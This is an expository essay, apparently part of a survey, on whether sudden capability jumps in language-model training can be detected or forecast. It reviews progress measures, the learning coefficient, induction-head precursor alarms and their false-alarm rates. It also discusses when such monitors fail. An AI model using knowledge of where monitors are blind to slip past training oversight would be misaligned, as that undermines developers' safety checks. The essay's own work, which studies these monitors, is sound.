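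Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 1. The average loss then falls by 0.0004 nats. If the average was 2.5 nats, that is a drop of less than 0.02%, and nobody will notice it among the other small gains.

To find such drops, one can look at the loss on each example separately. But an example may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times, and its own curve can then look smooth too. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore also separate the changes in loss by the direction in which the weights moved. They call the method POLCA, for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights at checkpoint $t$ and $b$ a direction of unit length. The part of the change in the loss on example $x$ that comes from movement along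 $b$ is approximately

$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_t(x,b)\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle^2.$$

The first term multiplies the slope of the loss along $b$ by the distance the weights moved along it. The second corrects for the curvature $\lambda_t$. At each checkpoint, the researchers choose the directions in which the loss has the strongest curvature, and they later discard those along which the loss rose over training as a whole. Adding up the changes over time gives one curve for each pair of example and direction. A clustering algorithm then groups examples with similar curves, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

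The team tried this on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clusters of the ordinary loss curves corresponded to digit positions in the answer. Clustering the POLCA curves also recovered the skill of carrying a digit, which the ordinary curves did not reveal. The team also found interpretable clusters in a model of English text.

POLCA needs checkpoints from the whole run, so researchers can use it to explain a finished run but not to give warning during one. Kangaslahti and colleagues date the start of a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most. Even a curve that bends gently has such a moment, so the date doesn't prove that the change was sharp. If hidden breakthroughs are as common as Kangaslahti and colleagues argue, Hoogland and colleagues have more reason to worry that transitions may be too frequent for anyone to sort out the important ones.

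### The gap between evaluations

Even a continuous score for the right skill gives no trend to extrapolate if the whole rise happens between two evaluations. If a transition lasts $d$ steps and a developer evaluates every $g$ steps, with $g$ larger than $d$, the chance that any evaluation falls inside the transition is $d/g$.

The published Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the experiments only show that the jumps are shorter than that. If a jump lasts 200 steps, there is a one in five chance that a checkpoint falls inside it, and one point is hardly enough to establish a trend. To be sure of three points, a developer would have to evaluate at least every 66 steps, which takes nearly 2,200 evaluations over the whole run, compared with 143 at the published spacing. At that spacing, the model would also have had the capability for an average of 500 steps,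 or about a billion tokens, before anyone tested for it.

Induction heads formed over about 2.5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. With checkpoints 2 billion tokens apart, at least one would always fall during a transition of that length. A trillion-token run with 20 evenly spaced checkpoints has one every 50 billion tokens, so the chance of a checkpoint falling during the transition would be 5 percent.

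Finding when a jump happened takes far fewer tests after training. Baherwani and colleagues found that the models kept a capability once they had it, which allowed a binary search. They could test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of the half that must contain the jump, and so on, which takes about eight tests for 154 checkpoints. This method can't give warning during training because the later checkpoints don't exist yet. A developer can, however, save checkpoints often, evaluate them rarely, and go back to the saved ones after a score jumps to see how the capability arrived, although this gives no advance warning.

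### Forecasts from other models and other tasks

Even if the score is flat before a jump, another measurement may show a trend. Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine proposed one candidate in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). A model that is too weak to do a task may be able to do it after fine-tuning on examples, so fine-tuning shifts the point at which the capability appears toward less capable models. As Barez and colleagues describe the method, the researchers fit the size of this shift as a function of the amount of fine-tuning data and call the result an emergence law.

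Suppose the capability appears at 1 unit of training compute in models fine-tuned on 3,000 examples, at 2 units with 2,000 examples, and at 3 units with 1,000 examples. A straight line through these points predicts that it will appear at 4 units without fine-tuning, even though every model tested so far scores zero when it isn't fine-tuned. A real emergence law may not be a straight line. Using only small models, Snell's team predicted whether capabilities would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

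Where this method works, the claim that a new mechanism has no earlier trend is too strong, because the number of training examples a model needs falls as the model improves, even while its score stays flat. If the same law holds between checkpoints of a single run, a method that predicts a factor of four ahead could predict the end of the run from a checkpoint a quarter of the way through. The method only covers capabilities that somebody has named in advance and can write training examples for. For a dangerous capability, that means training small models to do the dangerous thing. Results also vary between random seeds, so a jump in any one run may come some way before or after the predicted point.

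Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for regularities across tasks. They tested models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters from four families, at about 20 checkpoints each, on 91 tasks. Of the tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 chained simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. When the team counted a task as learned at 80 percent accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation fell to about 0.5 when the threshold was a fixed fraction of each model's own best score. Models usually learned a composite task no earlier than its components, but in 22 of 76 cases they learned it before at least one of them. A stable order is compatible with the random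 timing of jumps in the Pythia experiments, because individual jumps can shift from run to run while easy tasks still tend to come before hard ones.

The researchers then tried to predict the learning curve of a composite task without using any of its scores. They represented each task by the model's average activations when it answers correctly, and measured how similar the tasks were. The predicted accuracy on the held-out task $c$ at step $t$ is a weighted sum of the accuracies on other tasks,

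$$\hat a_c(t)=\sum_j \beta_j\,a_j(t).$$

The weights $\beta_j$ depend on the similarities and stay the same throughout training. Over 26 held-out tasks, the average $R^2$, here the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model. This measure can be high when the predicted curve has the right shape but is at the wrong height. Basing the predictions on simple tasks alone raised the average $R^2$ for the largest model slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but more than doubled the average error, from 10 to 24 percentage points.

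The formula for step $t$ uses the other tasks' scores at step $t$, so it predicts the score on an untested task at the present step. It also requires a model that can already do the task, because the task's representation comes from correct answers. The team left out tasks with almost flat curves, most of which involved spelling words backwards and stayed near zero throughout training. The method therefore covers skills that combine familiar ones and that the model learns. A developer could use it to reconstruct how such a skill developed without testing old checkpoints on it, but not to tell whether a score of zero is about to jump.

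The stable order is more promising for early warning. If earlier models nearly always learned one skill soon after certain others, seeing those others in a new model suggests that it will soon learn that skill too. Liu and colleagues propose using their tasks to check whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. However, they scored every task by exact match, so the length of the answers may partly determine when some skills appear on that schedule. Such a schedule also can't include a dangerous capability that first appears in the run being monitored.

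## Do new mechanisms leave internal traces before they work?

The third premise of the argument is that monitors detect a new mechanism only when it already works. In the Pythia experiments, the probability of the correct token stayed very small until it jumped, which fits the premise. But a score computed from the output can't show whether a mechanism was already forming inside the network. Researchers have examined the internals of several networks while such scores were still flat, and the clearest case is a small transformer that learned to add.

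### Grokking and the addition circuit

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported the first cases of grokking, a long delay between memorising and generalising, in small transformers trained on arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside the network during that delay in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got all the training pairs right but nearly all the others wrong. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), test accuracy rose to almost 100 percent. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so only weights that keep lowering the loss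 stay large. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok.

The finished network adds by rotating around circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding $b$ means turning further by $w_k b$, and 113 lands on the same point as 0, just as modular addition requires. The network carries this out in three steps:

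1. The embedding, the first layer of weights, converts $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers multiply these to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle. The combined cosine, for example, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly $\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$. The score is highest for the correct answer, because every cosine is then 1.

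The network the team studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, because the right answer would score 1 and the two wrong answers next to it on the circle would score 0.998. Different frequencies place different numbers side by side. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number one above it scores about −2.

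The formula in the third step accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the network's outputs. Ablation also supports the formula. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70 percent.

### Restricted and excluded loss

A progress measure is an internal quantity that changes gradually while a mechanism forms, before the behaviour changes. Nanda and colleagues built two by repeating their ablations at earlier points in training. To compute the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the output that belong to the five key frequencies, plus a constant. This loss is low if the addition circuit can do the task alone. To compute the excluded loss, they deleted only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss is low if the network can answer those pairs from memory, without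 the circuit.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the network still answers the training pairs correctly but relies less and less on memory. It still does badly on new pairs because its output comes partly from the circuit and partly from the memorised solution, which is useless for new pairs. The circuit needs less total weight than the memorised solution, so weight decay favours it. During cleanup, weight decay removes the memorised solution, and test loss drops.

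The addition circuit is a new mechanism by the definition used here. The excluded loss, an ablation test, shows no sign that the network uses the key frequencies until about epoch 1,400. Amplification of what was already in the random starting weights can't fully explain the circuit. Those weights contain a little of every frequency, and training could have amplified five of them, but a random network has no parts that combine the angles of two numbers into the angle of their sum.

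Yet the circuit grew gradually. Restricted loss fell during the 8,000 epochs in which test loss showed no sign of this growth. Each epoch was a single training step in this experiment, so the lead time, the number of steps between an alarm and the event it warns of, could have been several thousand steps. The second premise, that a new mechanism has no earlier trend to continue, is therefore true of the behaviour but not of the restricted loss.

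However, Nanda and colleagues read the five frequencies off the finished network. At epoch 5,000, a monitor would have had to pick them from 56 possible ones, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five. The researchers also tracked the Gini coefficient, which measures how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies and doesn't require choosing them in advance. It rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was already falling. The total size of the weights also requires no hindsight, and it fell smoothly while the circuit formed. But weight decay can shrink weights for many reasons, so the fall is weak evidence of a circuit. Even with the right frequencies, the researchers had no way to predict when test loss would drop.

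### Parity learning

The idea of a progress measure comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022). They studied parity, the kind of task that Baherwani and colleagues later gave to transformers. In their version, the network predicts a single output, the product of $k$ out of $n$ input bits, each written as 1 or −1. A guess that identifies only two of three relevant bits predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so getting close doesn't lower the error rate. Most of the networks made no visible progress for a long time, and then the error fell rapidly.

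Two results suggest that training does not find the right bits by random search. A random search would sometimes get lucky and finish early, but Barak and colleagues saw no such case in a million runs. The time to success also depended mostly on the random starting weights. Runs that began from the same weights took about equally long even when they trained on different random examples.

Their explanation is that the gradient, which determines how training shifts each weight, slightly favours the relevant bits from the start. For a single neuron whose weights all start at 1, the average gradient is larger on the relevant bits than on the others by order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. With three relevant bits, this gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so it is small but present at the first step. Training gradually amplifies the right weights, and the error changes only once they are large enough. For an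 idealised network with at least three relevant bits, the team proved that when $n$ is large, the error is at least 49 percent for almost all of the training time.

Barak and colleagues defined progress measures as single numbers, computed from the current state of training, that predict how long success will take. One they tried is the largest distance that any weight has moved since the start,

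$$\rho_t = \max_i |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|.$$

This measure revealed progress while the loss was flat, and it distinguished a network that was learning parity from one trained on noise. Researchers can compute it during training without knowing which bits matter, so they don't always need the finished mechanism to measure progress. But these networks had only one thing to learn. A language model's weights move for many reasons at once, so a large movement would be hard to interpret.

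Later work sometimes uses the term "progress measure" more loosely. In *Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a quantity qualifies if it shows whether grokking has occurred, even if it doesn't predict when. The paper proposes the average distance between the embeddings of successive numbers, which is much simpler than a Fourier analysis, and reports that this distance changes almost exactly as the test loss does. It is therefore a good way to track generalisation without test data, but it can't serve as a warning, which would have to come before the test loss changes.

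### Syntactic attention before grammar

Internal changes have also preceded new abilities in models trained on real language. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer version of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words, and studied how it learns grammar. Earlier research on fully trained BERT models had found attention heads that specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head might connect "nests" with "ugly" and another might connect it with "builds".

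The team tracked this syntactic attention by checking how often the best head for each relation picked out the right word in newspaper text. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. The model passes a pair if it scores the acceptable sentence higher.

In all three training runs, the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The BLiMP score began to rise sharply in the second part of the drop. The jumps remained when the researchers used continuous metrics.

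To test whether grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, the team added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded this attention. After 100,000 steps, ordinary models scored 74 percent on BLiMP, where guessing scores 50. Models trained with the penalty scored 67 percent. Grammatical ability therefore depends partly on syntactic attention, though the penalised models still scored well above chance. Rewarding syntactic attention left the score at 74 percent and made the model worse at predicting hidden words.

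Syntactic attention has two weaknesses as an early warning. Its lead time is short, since the jumps in attention and BLiMP both happened within about 10,000 steps. Extrapolating from earlier checkpoints would also have missed both jumps, so a monitor would have had to raise an alarm when attention jumped.

Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between the strength of syntactic attention and the model's abilities across runs with different starting weights. They suggest that syntactic attention may only have to reach some threshold before grammatical ability can follow. When they applied the penalty only briefly at the start of training, syntactic attention jumped sooner than usual. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump, and long enough suppression eliminated it.

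### Recall circuits before facts

The attention circuits in *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) formed more gradually. The researchers trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. They assigned these facts at random and tested the model on sentences worded differently from those it had seen about each person, so it could do well only if it had stored the facts.

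The model quickly learned general statistics, such as how common each city was. Its loss then plateaued at the level an ideal model would reach using these statistics but no information about individuals. After the plateau, it gradually learned who lived where.

To name a person's employer, the model needs attention heads that fetch information from the position of the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested whether these heads improved during the plateau. They saved a reference model at various points in its training, then trained new models that each used the attention patterns from one saved version throughout training. The new models learned faster when the patterns came from later in the plateau, and they had no plateau when the patterns came from after it.

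Their explanation is that the training signal travels back along the same route. When the model gets an employer wrong, the correction should reach the part of the network that processes the name. If attention is spread over irrelevant words, most of the correction goes to those words instead. The earliest attention patterns fit this account. At steps 500 and 1,000, the model attended less to names and more to words that indicate the type of fact, such as "works for". Fresh models learned more slowly with these patterns than with those of an untrained network.

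Measuring the model's attention to names is easy during training, unlike running the experiment with saved patterns. This attention rose throughout the plateau, so here a gradual internal trend came before any visible ability.

Turning this trend into a forecast would be harder, because the length of the plateau depended on the data. It grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data and shrank when some people appeared more often than others. The same amount of attention to names could therefore mean a long or a short wait. The circuit is also a general mechanism for retrieving facts. It would presumably form the same way whether the facts concerned employers or pathogens, so detecting it would help little in predicting which facts the model was about to learn.

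### The local learning coefficient

Researchers have to know which attention pattern to look for before they can use the measures for grammar and facts. They don't need to know this to use the learning coefficient, the complexity term $\lambda$ in singular learning theory. Its local version describes how precisely the weights near one point have to be set to keep the loss low.

Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks as

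$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a further geometric quantity that matters less.

If a model has a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the loss stays below $\epsilon$ for weights between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the volume is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$ instead, it is flatter near its minimum and $\lambda$ is 1/4. Making $\epsilon$ 10,000 times smaller shrinks the range of good weights a hundredfold in the first case, but only tenfold in the second. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. A model with a low coefficient is therefore simple in the sense that many changes to its weights do no harm.

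Nobody can compute this volume directly for a model with millions of weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient by taking a random walk from each checkpoint. The walk favours low loss and has a pull back towards the starting point $w^*$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big[\,\text{average loss along the walk} - \text{loss at } w^*\,\big],$$

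where $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the walk favours low loss. If many nearby settings are almost as good as $w^*$, the walk finds them easily and the estimate is low. Strictly speaking, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. The team got stable estimates anyway when the pull was strong enough.

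They tracked the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They marked a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off, then checked what else had changed. Up to step 900, the model learned which word tends to follow which. From then until step 6,500, it learned common phrases and began to use word positions. Previous-token heads developed between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, and the model began to learn from context as they did. Because previous-token heads developed first, they are a candidate signal for forecasting induction heads. The team found no notable change in the fifth and last stage.

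The induction circuit left an even earlier trace. During the second stage, the heads that would later form it began to write to and read from the same directions in the network's activations. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the circuit's foundations were in place before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. But they identified these heads by the role the heads took on later, so someone monitoring training at step 5,000 would not have known which pairs to watch.

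A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to fit a linear rule to the examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on inputs with unusually large values. The coefficient fell during this period, while many weights in the normalisation layers, which rescale activations, went to zero. Ordinary test scores would have shown only the improvement. Simpler measures of the loss surface's curvature didn't show clear stage boundaries in this model.

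The learning coefficient can register a change that nobody had thought to test for, but these experiments don't show that it gives warning. The team found the boundaries between stages by smoothing each curve and looking for where it flattened, and a flat stretch is hard to recognise until the curve starts moving again. After training, they also matched the stages with events, and they leave open whether changes in the coefficient cause changes in behaviour. Similar stages did appear with different starting weights, so the results are not peculiar to one run.

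*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) uses another measure that doesn't require identifying a mechanism first. It measures synergy, the information that a group of neurons carries jointly but its members don't carry separately. In small networks learning addition modulo 97, synergy peaked early in runs that later grokked and was lower or soon collapsed in runs that didn't.

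This is closer to a forecast, because the peak came before the outcome. But Clauw and colleagues produced the failures by choosing unsuitable settings, such as a weight decay of 10 or 50 where 2 had worked, so the missing peak may just reflect settings the developer already knew about. They call their evidence preliminary and say the prediction needs testing on more models. They also say their method, which groups 250 neurons into ten clusters and searches through the combinations, would be difficult to apply to larger networks.

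### Would a monitor have had these measures in time?

Barez and colleagues object that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to checkpoints saved earlier in training. They write that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective in this way, including the evidence for the learning coefficient.

The objection is decisive against the restricted loss as Nanda's team computed it, because its definition includes the five frequencies of the finished network. It is weaker against syntactic attention and attention to names, because a developer could compute either one at each checkpoint if someone had already thought of it. These studies lack a rule, fixed in advance, for how large a change should trigger an alarm and how soon the ability should then follow. They also concentrate on abilities that did arrive. None of them reports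 how often a similar internal change occurred without a new ability following, so they give no false-alarm rate.

A defender of monitoring can reply that researchers have to study the finished mechanism only once. After that, they know its precursors and can look for them in every later run. Modular addition shows how this might work. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm in networks with other depths, primes and amounts of training data. In the next run, a monitor could track all 56 frequencies and watch for a few that start to stand out, without having to guess the five in advance.

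Knowing a mechanism can also help researchers predict what will happen in new situations. In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. According to Barez and colleagues, this explanation predicted two effects that experiments then confirmed. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising when trained further on too little data.

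Reuse works only if the next model builds the ability in the same way. It may not, since Yin and Steinhardt found that larger models relied mainly on function-vector heads for tasks where induction heads had seemed central. Lead times may not carry over either, since the length of the plateau in factual learning varied with the data. Most grokking experiments use small datasets, many repetitions and strong weight decay, and Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the quantitative results of these experiments carry over to large-scale pretraining. The addition circuit also took a great deal of manual work to decipher, even though it does one simple task in a one-layer network.

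Reuse doesn't help with a dangerous capability that no earlier model has had, because there is no finished mechanism to learn from. A monitor might still detect familiar components, such as heads that retrieve facts, but harmless skills use those too. That leaves general measures like the learning coefficient, which can show that something has changed but not what. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to stand out in its curve, because they estimate the coefficient from the average loss, which a rare skill hardly affects. They point to follow-up work from 2025 that estimates it for single parts of a network and on chosen kinds of text, which should make it more sensitive to a narrow skill. But choosing the text requires knowing which capability to look for.

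## Can a transition be forecast before it happens?

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at step 5,000 of a training run and a new ability appears at step 6,000. The timing alone doesn't make the alarm a forecast, because it might also go off in runs where the ability never appears, or the person who set its threshold might have looked at the outcome first. The experiments on grammar, factual recall and modular addition had no alarm rule fixed in advance, so they don't count as forecasts.

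*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, sets out how to score such forecasts. The event needs a fixed definition, such as a score above a certain value. Howe first defined it as reaching half of a run's own maximum, but dropped that definition because outliers distorted the maximum. The forecaster sees only the measurements up to the current step and may raise one alarm. An alarm after the event gets no credit, and a run with the event but no alarm counts as a miss.

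Measuring the false-alarm rate requires negative cases, which are runs where the ability never forms. These are hard to identify because a run without the ability may simply have ended too early. Howe therefore created some by removing something the ability needs from the training data or the architecture. Howe chose thresholds that gave at most 5 percent false alarms on one set of runs, then evaluated them on another. For the strictest tests, Howe published every number in the rule before training the models used to test it.

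### A forecast of induction heads

The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They learned an artificial language in which the current token determines the probabilities of the next one and stretches of text often repeat. The distance between repetitions varied, so the models couldn't copy from a fixed position. Howe counted induction as present once a model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

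The alarm relied on the previous-token head, the earlier half of the induction circuit. It went off when the first layer's previous-token score reached 0.10. This score measures attention to the token just before. In all 30 runs, the alarm went off before induction appeared, with a median lead time of 975 steps, or about 15 percent of training. Runs with earlier alarms also acquired induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 between the two times (95 percent confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995).

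Howe then looked for the best possible alarm based on the training loss, choosing its threshold with full knowledge of the outcomes. This alarm reached the same correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps and in the worst case it came 25 steps late, so it detected the jump as it happened. Howe had registered correlation as the measure for this comparison and reports that this was a mistake, since a rule can rank runs perfectly without giving advance warning in any of them. A slight early improvement in copying did not predict the timing (correlation −0.03), so the internal measurement added information that behaviour didn't show.

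Howe used the first 15 runs to forecast that induction would appear 975 steps after the alarm, give or take 150. The forecast held in all 15 remaining runs. Ignoring the alarm and always predicting step 6,525, the middle of the observed range, would have given an error of at most 875 steps. The alarm therefore narrowed the uncertainty considerably, although the uncertainty was not very large to begin with.

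Two blind tests followed, each with ten new models and three negatives. In one, Howe made the models wider and the repetitions rarer, and all ten intervals contained the event. In the other, Howe replaced the language with a new one of the same kind, and nine of the ten intervals contained the event, as expected of intervals designed to do so 90 percent of the time. There were no false alarms in either test.

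The same order of events appears in public language models that Howe didn't train. In the Pythia models, the previous-token score was already about ten times its baseline after 1.07 billion tokens, while the induction score was still 0.019. By the next public checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score was 0.93. A checkpoint of OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the previous-token head after 1 billion tokens but showed no advantage on repeated text. The advantage was present at the next checkpoint in Howe's comparison, at 21 billion tokens. These models confirm the order but can't be used to test the forecast, because the checkpoints are too far apart and each configuration has only one run.

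So the third premise of the argument, that monitors detect a new mechanism only once it works, is false for induction in these small transformers. An ingredient of the mechanism forms first, and a monitor can measure it if its designers know what to look for.

### When the precursor has another use

Howe's artificial language made the forecast easier than it looks, because the appearance of a previous-token head in that language was a strong sign of induction. The current token is enough to predict the next one, so attending to the token before it is useful only for exploiting repetition. When Howe trained ten models on the same language without any repetition, their previous-token scores never rose above 0.061, although Howe had expected the head to form anyway.

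Howe then tried to trigger false alarms with a language in which the next token depends partly on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head helps even when nothing repeats. Howe trained ten models on this language under conditions that prevented induction, and the alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Howe solved this with a combined alarm, specified in advance, that required two signals at the same evaluation, the previous-token score and the first slight improvement in copying. The alarm did not go off in any of the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where induction did form, the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which induction formed, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The copying signal wasn't reliable alone either, since it gave a brief false alarm in two of the ten successful runs.

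A dangerous capability may well share its parts with harmless ones, so a real monitor's situation is probably closer to the trap than to the first language. The combined alarm also lacks some of the internal measurement's appeal, because it cannot go off until the behaviour starts to change.

The timing rule also failed. Halving the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size, the number of texts per step, made it 2.35 times as long. In the trap language, the combined alarm always came more than 1,500 steps before the event, so the interval of 825 to 1,125 steps would have missed all ten events.

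Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm usually came about 84 percent of the way to the event. This suggested forecasting the event by multiplying the step of the alarm instead of adding to it, which puts the event at between 1.11 and 1.36 times that step. In a third blind test, at a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used, all five events fell inside that range. But the range is wide. After an alarm at step 5,500, it covers the 1,375 steps from 6,105 to 7,480, which is not much narrower than the 1,750 steps that contained all 30 events in the original experiment. The new rule is therefore useful mainly when the settings change, because for familiar settings it adds little to what is already known from earlier runs.

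### Monitors that fail when the training recipe changes

Before studying language models, Howe tested forecasts of grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising, on 466 training runs. Some networks learned modular arithmetic and others learned to recognise handwritten digits. In some runs, Howe intervened in training in ways that shifted the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

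For the digit networks, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps under ordinary training, with no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. One of those signals was the total size of the weights. When Howe held the weights at sizes where ordinary networks never generalise, the networks could still generalise, and an alarm based on weight size gave no warning. The combined forecaster also failed, because the intervention had changed the signals that had kept its false alarms down.

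A plain probe of what the network had learned still gave thousands of steps of warning, but was more prone to false alarms. Howe recovered 12,400 steps of warning by using the probe only while the weights were within a range where grokking was possible. That range came from earlier work on the mechanism, not from fitting the monitor to these runs. This is some evidence that knowledge of a mechanism transfers better than a fitted threshold.

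Two other results are discouraging. In the arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5 percent, because some networks that never generalised showed more signs of progress than the successful ones did before their jump. A probe that needed no labelled data seemed at first to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it had mostly detected Howe's interference with the training, and it failed when Howe tried to confirm the result on new runs.

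### What can zero false alarms in 33 runs prove?

Howe reports no false alarms across 33 negatives. If the true false-alarm rate is $f$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-f)^n$. The largest rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of this is

$$f = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 33 runs, this comes to 8.7 percent. A monitor that raises a false alarm in one of every twelve harmless runs would have about a 6 percent chance of matching Howe's record, and one that does so in one of every fifty would have about an even chance.

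That figure also mixes results from two different alarms. The 33 negatives include ten runs without repetition, five one-layer models that can't form the circuit, six from the first two blind tests and ten in the trap language, which leaves two for the third blind test. The previous-token alarm went off in all ten trap runs, so the record of zero false alarms in 33 negatives must come from the combined alarm. But the intervals that held in 10 out of 10 and 9 out of 10 cases started from the previous-token alarm.

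In the runs without repetition, the previous-token score was too low to trigger the combined alarm, whatever the copying signal did. The ten trap runs are therefore the real test of the second condition. They produced no false alarms, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26 percent. Even this bound assumes that future negatives will resemble the ones Howe built. A language that rewards both signals without allowing induction might falsely trigger the combined alarm, just as the trap language triggered the simple one.

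Howe acknowledges that the study covered only one capability, used small models and artificial languages, and relied on a precursor that earlier research had already identified. Howe registered the predictions in advance as time-stamped entries in Howe's own public repository, so no outside body held them. Still, Howe reports the failed predictions alongside the successful ones, and the main experiment ran entirely on a single consumer graphics card, so another team could repeat it cheaply.

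### Critical slowing down

Researchers who study abrupt changes in the climate, ecosystems and power grids have looked for warning signs that don't require knowing a particular precursor. They most often use critical slowing down, as *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) explains. As a stable state nears instability, the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances.

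The simplest description is

$$dx = -\lambda x\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the stable state, $\lambda$ is the rate at which the system returns to it (not the learning coefficient, which has the same symbol), $dW$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is its strength. Without noise, a disturbance shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so recovery takes a time of about $1/\lambda$. With noise, the average of $x^2$ grows at the rate $\sigma^2$ and shrinks at the rate $2\lambda$ times its own size. The two balance when the variance is

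$$\operatorname{Var}(x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}.$$

The correlation between $x$ now and $x$ a time $\tau$ later, called the autocorrelation, is $e^{-\lambda\tau}$. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero, both numbers rise. The table shows this for $\sigma=1$ and $\tau=1$.

| Return rate λ | Recovery time | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 0.99 |

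Someone who can't measure $\lambda$ can still see the fluctuations in $x$ grow larger and last longer. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) derives the same two signs for systems that change in discrete steps, as a network does during training.

The warning depends on a gradual loss of stability. Suppose a marble sits in a shallow dip next to a deeper one. If the shallow dip slowly flattens, the marble rolls back more and more slowly before it escapes. But one strong jolt can throw the marble over the ridge while the dip keeps its shape. In that case $\lambda$ doesn't change, so neither the variance nor the autocorrelation rises before the jump. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) describes another case that may give no warning, in which conditions change so fast that the system can't keep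 up with its moving equilibrium.

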